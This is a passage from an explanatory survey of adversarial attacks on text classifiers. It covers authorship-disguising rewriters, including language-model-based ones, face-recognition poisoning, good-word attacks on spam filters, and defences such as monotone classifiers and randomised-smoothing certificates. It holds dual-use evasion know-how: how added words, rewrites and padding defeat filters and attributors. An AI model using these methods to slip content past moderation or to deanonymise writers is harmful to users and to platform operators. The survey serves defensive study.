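An investigator who assumes the wrong tool gains much less. Training the attributor on DS-PAN raised its accuracy on Mutant-X posts from 44.3% to 57.3%. After training on Mutant-X, its accuracy on DS-PAN posts was only 48.5%, slightly below the 50.7% it reached when trained without any disguised examples. That 2.2-point drop is about seven of the 300 test posts, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there was clearly no benefit. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on disguised posts tends to help even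 when the assumption is wrong, which is true on average but not for training on Mutant-X and testing on DS-PAN.

Retraining also lowered the attributor's accuracy on undisguised posts, by about ten points when the training data contained all three kinds of post. An investigator can avoid much of this loss by first checking whether a text is disguised and then choosing the appropriate attributor. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier research in which software recognised text from existing disguise tools with high accuracy. They suggest that future software might identify the exact tool.

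Results varied widely between people. With DS-PAN, the attributor always recognised one blogger, with or without retraining, and never got more than 35% of another's posts right. Accuracy on a third blogger's posts rose from 45% to 80% with retraining. A writer therefore can't judge their own risk from a tool's average success rate.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the results apply to a real leak. The attributor knew that the author was one of 15 people, whereas an investigator may have hundreds of suspects and no guarantee that the author is among them. Also, no one searched for a new disguise that would beat the retrained attributor. That would be a serious omission in a test of spam filters, but it matters less here because the author of a memo can't change its disguise after it is published.

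### Rewriting the whole text

DS-PAN and Mutant-X mostly make local edits, which leave much of the writer's sentence structure in place. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2024), in *TAROT*, instead trained a small language model to write the whole text again. They started with a model that simplifies text and rewarded it for keeping the meaning while changing the style:

reward = similarity of meaning + (1 − similarity of style)

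Two neural networks measure the similarities by comparing embeddings of the original and the rewrite. The researchers trained two versions, TAROT-PPO and TAROT-DPO, which differ in how the model learns from the reward.

The table compares them with other methods on film reviews by ten authors. "Synonyms" and ALISON make local edits, while GPT-3.5 rewrites the text given a simple instruction. The researchers also checked whether a classifier could still classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the original, from 0 to 1.

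| Method | Author correctly named | Opinion correctly classified | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 99.8% | 73.5% | – |
| Synonyms | 94.5% | 70.4% | 0.92 |
| ALISON | 89.6% | 61.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.34 |
| TAROT-PPO | 88.9% | 63.5% | 0.38 |
| TAROT-DPO | 34.7% | 57.1% | 0.30 |

Loiseau and colleagues then retrained the attributor, once on disguised reviews alone and once on an equal mix of disguised and original reviews. Retraining made it better at identifying who wrote reviews disguised with either kind of local edit. It generally helped less against the rewriting methods, but training on the mix did improve the attributor against GPT-3.5 and TAROT-DPO, the version of TAROT that had hidden the reviewers best.

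TAROT-PPO resisted retraining on these reviews, but it had little protection to lose, because the attributor was right about 88.9% of the disguised reviews before it had seen any disguised examples. TAROT-PPO worked better on blog posts by ten authors, where it cut the original attributor's accuracy from 61.1% to 29.1%.

The rewrites also change what people say. One reviewer loved a film's story but found it "a tad corny at times". TAROT-DPO removed the criticism and added praise for the film's action and humour, which the reviewer hadn't mentioned. Loiseau and colleagues designed their method for organisations that want to analyse texts without revealing who wrote them. For that purpose, it may be enough that a favourable review stays favourable. But in a leaked memo, an invented detail could mislead readers and discredit the source.

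### Newer rewriting models

More recent evidence also favours rewriting. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model five samples of a person's writing and asked it to describe the writer's tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length. The model then rewrote the person's other texts to suppress those habits. On Google reviews by nine prolific reviewers, this lowered an attributor's F1 score from 77 to 21 (out of 100). Retraining the attributor on the rewritten reviews raised its score to 35.

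By the formula above, retraining restored about a quarter of the loss, compared with 69% and 97% in the blogger experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, attributors and measures of success, but it is consistent with the TAROT results. A score of 35 still leaves some risk of identification, since random guessing among nine equally active reviewers would be right about 11% of the time.

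The result also depends on the model that does the rewriting. The figures above are for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. With MiniCPM3, another small model, the original attributor's score fell only to 48, though the rewrites stayed closer to the original meaning. Neither model is among the strongest available in 2026, and the attributor was a version of BERT, which dates from 2018. The study therefore doesn't show whether writers would stay hidden if both sides used the best current models. A stronger model might write more neutral prose, but one used as the attributor might also detect traces of an author that BERT misses.

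*Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that protection varied between people, as it did in the blogger experiment. Simply asking a language model to hide the writer's identity worked well on average, but the writers fell into two groups, one that gained a lot of protection and one that gained little. Targeting the habits that gave each writer away reduced this gap.

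Another approach is to make people sound like others who write in a similar way. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to student forum posts so that researchers could share them with less risk to the students. The rewrites were harder to attribute than the originals, even for a model built for authorship attribution, but the method has no formal privacy guarantee.

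### One post or a whole account

Someone who posts regularly under a pseudonym is harder to hide than someone who leaks one memo, because each post adds evidence. Suppose the style of each rewritten post is 1.5 times as likely to come from the true author as from another suspect. One post is weak evidence, but if the posts are independent, the ratios multiply, and 16 posts favour the true author by 1.5¹⁶, or about 657 to 1.

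Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, measured the effect on 250 accounts. They split each account's rewritten posts into two bundles and had an attributor try to match them. Their method chooses an account's rewrites together, picking the combination that makes the two bundles less like each other and more like those of other people.

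With one Reddit post in each bundle, the attributor's top eight guesses included the right account 2.9% of the time, no better than chance. With 16 blog posts in each bundle, they included it 61.4% of the time, even with the best version of the new method. Two older rewriting methods hid accounts less well, at 83.6% and 94.0%. Ma and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work, so an attributor retrained on the rewrites might identify accounts more often.

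Disguising writing style also doesn't hide the facts a person reveals. For example, a neutral style won't protect an employee whose memo describes a meeting that only six people attended. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can link pseudonymous accounts at scale using publicly available tools, and that the risk rises with each small fact a user posts.

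### Who can still make a move

Research on photographs shows most clearly why disguises for published material are so fragile. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied Fawkes and similar tools, which alter people's pictures to poison the face recognition systems that train on them. The systems are intended to then fail to recognise the same people in ordinary photographs.

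The order of events works against the user. The user alters a picture and posts it, a company copies it, and the company then decides how to train its system. The user can't change the company's copy, so the alteration has to defeat every system that anyone trains on it later. The company has two ways to win:

- It can adapt by running the same public tool on pictures of other people and training its system to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike.
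- It can wait until someone develops a better system that the old alterations don't fool.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both on pictures of 530 celebrities, using 20 of them in turn as the person seeking protection. An ordinary system misidentified these people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After the system adapted, it misidentified them no more often than anyone else. Waiting also worked, since Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a face recognition model released in March 2021 whose developers had not taken Fawkes into account.

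Switching to a better disguise gives little protection if many of a user's pictures still carry an older one. A newer version of Fawkes fooled one system every time when a user had applied it to all their pictures, but only 6% of the time when half of the pictures carried the older alterations.

The order is reversed when someone evades a system already in use, for example by changing their appearance before passing a camera. The operator commits to a system first, and the evader responds to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this kind of evasion favours the evader. Spammers and abusive posters are usually in the same position.

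These experiments used only face images, so their error rates can't be applied to writing. But the argument about timing doesn't depend on images. A disguised memo begins as an evasion attack, because the investigator trains an attributor on ordinary staff emails and then applies it to the memo. If the writer can test drafts against a similar attributor before publishing, the writer has the advantage at first. Once the memo is public, the writer can't change it but investigators can still retrain, so the advantage passes to them. Which side can still adapt therefore matters more than whether the attack counts as evasion or poisoning.

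The company's first strategy clearly works on text. Zhai and colleagues used it successfully, running known disguise tools on other posts and training on the results. The investigator needs the tool or a close enough imitation. The second strategy, waiting, is plausible for text but less well tested. The studies of rewriting compared old and retrained attributors of the same design, and didn't apply newer generations of attributors to texts disguised years earlier.

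Text does offer one escape that altered photographs don't. A picture protected by Fawkes must still look like its owner, so the person's features remain in it for a better system to find. A memo has to keep its message but not its author's style. Suppose a rewriting tool produced its output from the message alone, so that:

P(rewrite | message, author) = P(rewrite | message)

Two people with the same message would then be equally likely to produce any given rewrite, so no future attributor, however good, could tell them apart by style. Existing tools don't achieve this. If Khan and colleagues' tool had, the retrained attributor could have succeeded only by using the subject matter of the reviews, and nobody has shown that it did. Still, the equation explains why thorough rewriting might keep working after retraining when small edits don't, since rewriting can remove evidence that small edits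 only obscure.

### Is a temporary disguise worth having?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive face recognition, because technical disguises can't protect them permanently. They also warn that a disguise can make people less safe, since someone who trusts it may post pictures they would otherwise keep private. The same could happen to an employee who leaks a memo only because they trust a tool to keep them anonymous.

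Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, who defend obfuscation, reply that a disguise can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails, because it can delay the people analyzing the text, make their work harder and serve as a protest. The argument for delay is strong when the danger is temporary. For example, an employee who plans to leave the company in six months may need only a year of protection. The argument is weak for a dissident whose government may keep the text, and the power to punish its author, for decades.

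The blogger experiment gives some support to the argument that disguises make attribution harder even when the classifier is retrained. To attribute disguised posts, the investigator had to obtain the tools, disguise samples of every suspect's writing and retrain, and the resulting attributor was about ten points less accurate on ordinary posts. A determined investigator with one important memo will accept the extra work and lower accuracy, but an organisation that wants to monitor thousands of people may not. As more people use disguises, and more kinds of them, covering them all should become harder.

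A disguise can be a protest against surveillance even if it doesn't fool the software, but it can also attract attention. Software detected pictures altered by Fawkes and a similar tool with 99.8% precision and recall, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the police might single out people who use such tools.

Disguising a text may also harm bystanders. If a classifier has to pick an author from a fixed list of suspects, a successful disguise makes it pick the wrong person. Ma and colleagues warn that their method, which moves an account's style towards that of similar accounts, may make people more likely to mistake one user for another. In a small office, for example, a disguised memo may read as if a colleague wrote it.

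## Which classifiers resist added text by design?

Retraining protects a classifier against disguises that resemble those in its training data. The alternative is to limit in advance how far any added text can lower the score. A classifier that counts only evidence of harm can resist unlimited additions, but it makes more mistakes on ordinary messages. Classifying many altered copies of a text and taking a vote reduces accuracy on spam only slightly, but the guarantee covers only a handful of added words. Other designs make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

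### Counting only evidence of harm

A classifier is monotone if its harm score never falls when the value of a feature rises. Suppose the features record which words are present. Let x be the feature values of a harmful text that the classifier flags, and x′ the values after someone adds words. Two lines prove that the addition can't hide the text:

1. Adding words removes none of the original ones, so every feature in x′ is at least as large as in x.
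2. The score therefore can't fall: score(x′) ≥ score(x) > threshold.

The proof holds for any number of added words, even if the attacker knows every weight. The toy spam filter becomes monotone if the operator sets its four negative weights to zero.

Microsoft explains that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotone malware detector. Similarly, writing "fr33 pr1ze" can evade a monotone spam filter because it removes two incriminating words. Resisting added text also requires features that additions can't remove. If a filter gives weight to the word pair "free prize", for example, a sender can break up the pair by inserting "holiday" between the words.

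Dividing by the length of the text breaks the guarantee too. Suppose the filter without negative weights divides the total by the number of words and blocks anything above 0.6:

| Message | Total weight | Words | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim your free prize today | 5.0 | 5 | 1.00 | blocked |
| The same message with four neutral words added | 5.0 | 9 | 0.56 | delivered |

The feature for "prize" is now the word's share of the text. None of the added words has a negative weight, but they lengthen the text, so this share falls from 1/5 to 1/9 and line 1 of the proof is false. Networks such as BERT have a similar problem, because they combine information from different words using shares that add up to one, and an added word reduces the shares of the others.

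Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a related weakness in MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious programs from their raw bytes. Appending material to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the ordinary network. Restricting the weights to zero or above should have stopped the attack completely, but 0.6% of files still got through. MalConv fills the unused space after each file with a padding symbol, and training had made that symbol weak evidence of malware, probably because malicious files were shorter on average. Appended material replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence, which is why even random bytes worked. Fleshman and colleagues recommend forcing the padding symbol to carry no information.

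### What a monotone classifier costs

A monotone filter can't use good words to lower a legitimate message's spam score. In the toy example, once the negative weights are gone, a colleague's email ("Thursday meeting agenda: free prize draw today") and a spam message ("Free prize today") both score 3.5, so no threshold separates them.

Fleshman and colleagues measured this drawback on two public collections of email. They trained logistic regression on the 10,000 most common words, with and without the restriction on weights. Their attacker knew the filter's weights and appended the words whose weights were most negative.

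| Collection and filter | Accuracy without attack | Spam missed without attack | Share of blocked mail that was legitimate | Added words that got all spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 7 |
| 2006, no negative weights | 82.6% | 18.0% | 8.8% | impossible |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 2007, no negative weights | 93.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% | impossible |

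Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is acceptable because it consists mainly of missed attacks, and makers of security products would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs. The errors were mainly missed attacks in their malware tests, but in the spam tests the filters also blocked more legitimate mail, and few users would accept the 2006 filter. These were simple word filters, however, so the results don't show how much accuracy a monotone version of a modern text classifier would lose.

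Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, tested the idea on more than a million programs rather than on text. Their monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary one, and both wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless programs. The lower detection rate comes from both the monotone constraint and the removal of about half of the features, including those that attackers could easily change in either direction.

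They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either classifier flagged it. In one combination, the monotone classifier alone detected 56% of malware, the ordinary one 69%, and the pair 73%, again with about 1% false positives. An attacker who only adds features can then hide at most 17% of malware, the share that only the ordinary classifier detected. A mail service could combine two filters in the same way, though the gain would depend on how much their false positives overlap.

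A monotone classifier can also use evidence that an input is harmless, if that evidence is hard to fake. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures from trusted software companies as a feature, because a malware author can remove a signature but can't easily obtain one. For email, a comparable feature might be whether the recipient has written to the sender's authenticated address before.

Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried to recover accuracy by relaxing the restriction. But the proof then no longer holds, because if even one easily added word has a negative weight, adding it can get a borderline message through.

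This drawback is probably harder to accept in moderation than in spam filtering, because a monotone classifier can't learn to exempt posts that quote an insult to condemn it, even though the added words really do make those posts harmless.

Routine updates don't remove the monotone constraint, because the operator imposes it on every new version whatever the training data contains. The classifier still needs updates to detect new kinds of harm. Without retraining, the malware detection rate of Incer and colleagues' monotone classifier from March 2013 fell from 57% to 44% by June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The constraint doesn't stop data poisoning, because spam full of ordinary words can still give those words positive weights.

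### Judging each part separately

Multiple instance learning divides a text into parts and flags the text if any part is harmful. The training data needs only one label per text. If an email is spam, the algorithm assumes that at least one part is spam, and if it is legitimate, that every part is. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, combined the parts' spam probabilities p₁ to pₘ as follows:

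P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

If the sales pitch has a spam probability of 0.9 and an appended passage about meetings has 0.01, the email's spam probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.901. The harmless passage can't lower the result as long as it stays in its own part. The disadvantage is that small probabilities accumulate, so an innocent email with 100 parts, each with a probability of 0.01, gets 0.63.

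Jorgensen and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary filters on 36,674 emails, always training on older mail and testing on newer mail. They tried four ways of dividing an email into parts. One splits it into an upper and a lower half. Another sorts its words into three groups (typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral) and treats each group as a part.

The table shows recall, the share of spam that each filter caught. In the milder attack, the researchers added 500 good words to half of the spam and set each filter's threshold so that 90% of blocked messages were spam. In the extreme attack, they padded every spam message with all the good words that the filter used, assuming that the spammer knew the training data and the filter's features.

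| Filter | No attack | 500 good words in half the spam | Every good word in all the spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into three groups | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.743 |
| Email cut into halves | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.416 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 | 0.057 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 | 0.055 |

In the milder attack, half of the spam had no disguise, so a recall of 0.500 suggests that naive Bayes missed nearly all the disguised messages. Sorting the words worked much better, but Jorgensen and colleagues still judged that the extreme attack defeated every filter. In that attack, more than a fifth of the messages that the best filter blocked were legitimate.

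Sorting words by type resembles using a monotone classifier. When the researchers kept only the group of spam words, adding good words had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757. Good words therefore improve accuracy on ordinary mail, and the attacker exploits the filter's use of them. Fleshman and colleagues' filter without negative weights had a recall of 0.820 on mail from the same collection, which they present as an improvement on the 0.743 in the table. But their filter used 10,000 words and Jorgensen and colleagues' used only 500, so the design may not explain the difference.

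Those results are for filters trained on ordinary mail. Jorgensen and colleagues also trained filters on data in which half of the spam had ten good words added. Under the milder attack, this raised the recall of ordinary logistic regression by about a third, to roughly 0.75, and lowered that of the filter that sorts words to roughly 0.88, which was still the best result. When at least 30 words were added per message in the training data, good words began to make spam easier to catch. But the words added to the training and test messages came from the same list of 1,000, and the researchers warn that the benefit depends on this overlap. The main advantage of their own method is that it works without examples of the attack.

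Splitting an email in half by position protects a filter only if the good words stay separate from the spam text. When Jorgensen and colleagues put three good words before and after every six words of spam, instead of adding them all at the end, the recall of the filter that splits emails this way fell from 0.673 to 0.506. Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge point out in *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that a very large block of good words also works against this filter, because it spills into both halves.

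Using smaller parts leaves less room for good words, but a small part may not contain enough evidence to flag. In the original toy filter, "Claim your free prize today" scores 5.0 as one part, but adding "meeting", "agenda" and "attached" to the sentence lowers its score to 1.5. If the filter splits the original sentence into "Claim your free" and "prize today", each part scores 2.5, which is below the threshold of 3 even without good words.

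### Spreading weight over many features

A filter is easy to evade if a few good words have very negative weights. Regularisation reduces this risk by penalising large weights during training. Lowd and Meek used a form equivalent to minimising:

errors on the training data + (sum of all squared weights) / 2σ²

A smaller σ² means a larger penalty. Suppose "meeting", "agenda" and "attached" nearly always occur together in legitimate mail. A weight of −1.5 on "meeting" alone adds 2.25 to the sum of squared weights, while weights of −0.5 on all three words add only 0.75. Both choices give ordinary mail almost the same score, so the penalty favours the second. A spammer who adds only "meeting" then lowers the spam score by 0.5 instead of 1.5, but one who adds all three words still lowers it by 1.5.

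Lowd and Meek made the weights in their maximum entropy filter smaller by reducing σ² from 0.1 to 0.01. Attackers then had to add 60% to 100% more words to evade it. With the best word list, they needed about 14 to 18 words instead of 9. They also needed more test messages, but at most three times as many.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, also aimed to spread weight. Fleshman and colleagues describe the method as keeping the weights as even as possible, so that an attacker has to manipulate many features. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Fleshman and colleagues report that a similar approach to malware was ineffective. They also cite Secure-SVM, an Android malware detector that spreads weight. It detected 95% of malware in ordinary tests and 60% when attackers added features.

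Globerson and Roweis object that ordinary regularisation is generic, and use game theory to fit the protection to the task. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* likewise concludes that the right penalty depends on the kind of attack. Someone who adds a few words will choose the strongest ones, so the most relevant quantity is the size of the largest negative weight:

added words needed ≥ (score − threshold) / size of the strongest negative weight

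Given the strongest weights in Lowd and Meek's original filters, an attacker must add at least eight words to get the typical blocked spam message past naive Bayes, and at least two to get it past maximum entropy. These minimums are guaranteed, but an attacker can easily add a few dozen words to an email.

### Restoring the original text

An operator can also try to undo a disguise before classifying the text. If people can still read a disguised post, it must contain enough information to recover the message. For example, software with a dictionary can probably put the spaces back into "Ihateyou".

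In *No "Love" Lost*, Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020) built defences on this principle and tested them on five hate speech models against four known disguises. The defences matched or exceeded adversarial retraining. For some disguises, the F1 score was only 0.01 to 0.1 lower than without an attack. The defences complement retraining, which barely helped Gröndahl and colleagues' word classifiers when posts had no spaces. Restoring the spaces lets such a classifier match words from its training data again.

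Added words such as "love" are harder to remove. Jorgensen and colleagues note that the problem would be trivial if the operator knew exactly what the spammer had added, but that this is unrealistic. Lowd and Meek considered looking for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea because a spammer can instead use paragraphs found online that are rich in good words. A cleaning program that deletes too much might also remove the part of an innocent message that makes its meaning clear.

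Cutting off long messages is a crude way to remove added text. Jorgensen and colleagues tested a spam filter that read only the first 2,500 bytes of each email. It resisted good words added at the end fairly well, apparently because the limit removed many of them. When the filter read 10,000 bytes, its recall under attack fell to 0.627. The limit would not protect against good words added at the beginning, which could push the sales pitch past the cutoff.

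Moh and colleagues also invented a disguise that worked better than the older ones, then built a defence against it. Cleaning the text therefore has the same weakness as retraining on known attacks.

### Voting over altered copies

Certified robustness is a guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a classifier's label for a particular text. Randomised smoothing can provide this guarantee by classifying many randomly altered copies of the text and taking a vote. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) showed in *RS-Del* that deleting random pieces is enough to protect against insertions, deletions and replacements, and tested this on malware. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text classifiers with any number of classes.

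Suppose the software deletes each word with probability p, independently of the others, and an attacker has inserted k words. A copy loses all k of them with probability pᵏ. What remains is then a random copy of the original text, so it is as likely to get a "harmful" vote as before the attack. Even if every other copy votes "harmless":

harmful votes after the attack ≥ pᵏ × harmful votes before it

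If p = 0.9 and 99% of the votes are for "harmful" before the attack, at least 0.9⁶ × 99% = 52.6% are for "harmful" after six words are inserted, which is a majority. With seven, the minimum falls to 47.4%, so the guarantee covers up to six inserted words. It doesn't depend on which words the attacker inserts or where.

To cover more insertions, the operator has to delete more of the text. The table shows the most inserted words this bound can cover if every copy of the original is flagged, and how much of a 228-word email remains in an average copy.

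| Share of words deleted | Most inserted words covered | Words left out of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 46 |
| 90% | 6 | 23 |
| 95% | 13 | 11 |
| 99% | 68 | 2 |

Classifiers work surprisingly well on such fragments. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, a version of BERT trained on texts with 90% of the words deleted was 97.81% accurate on a spam collection, compared with 98.02% for the ordinary model. The median guarantee covered six edits of any kind, the maximum possible at that deletion rate. The largest median was eight edits, on satirical news, where accuracy fell from 94.22% to 92.07%. On film reviews, the median was only two edits and accuracy fell from 93.47% to 88.26%, perhaps because deleting one word such as "not" can reverse a review's meaning.

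Older guarantees offer little protection against added text. RanMASK's guarantee covers only replaced words, so it no longer holds after a single insertion. Huang and colleagues calculate that TextCRS guarantees nothing under their measure for texts longer than two words. Their own method withstood actual attacks better than RanMASK in 38 of 50 tests, but its advantage was less consistent against attacks that insert or delete words.

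The *RS-Del* method lets the operator extend the guarantee by requiring fewer harmful votes to flag a message. If the threshold is 10% of the votes, the bound in the example above covers 21 inserted words instead of six, but the filter also blocks any innocent message that gets more than 10% harmful votes.

Six words are enough to cover the three-word triggers that Wallace and colleagues found, but far too few to cover the stories and project notes that spammers hide in emails. Beyond the limit, the classifier may still give the right label, but it is not guaranteed to. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier flagged the original text. It is statistical because software can only estimate the vote from a sample. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose each label and 4,000 more to calculate the guarantee, with 95% confidence.

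Newer research tries to improve the tradeoff. *AdaptDel* (2025) replaces the fixed deletion rate with an adaptable one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for certificates that need less computation than ordinary smoothing, which it puts at about 2,000 model runs per input. A mail service that handles millions of messages a day could hardly do that many runs for every message, but it might reserve smoothing for messages that a faster filter scores as uncertain. An attacker could then add words that make the faster filter confident that a message is harmless, and the message would never reach the smoothed classifier.
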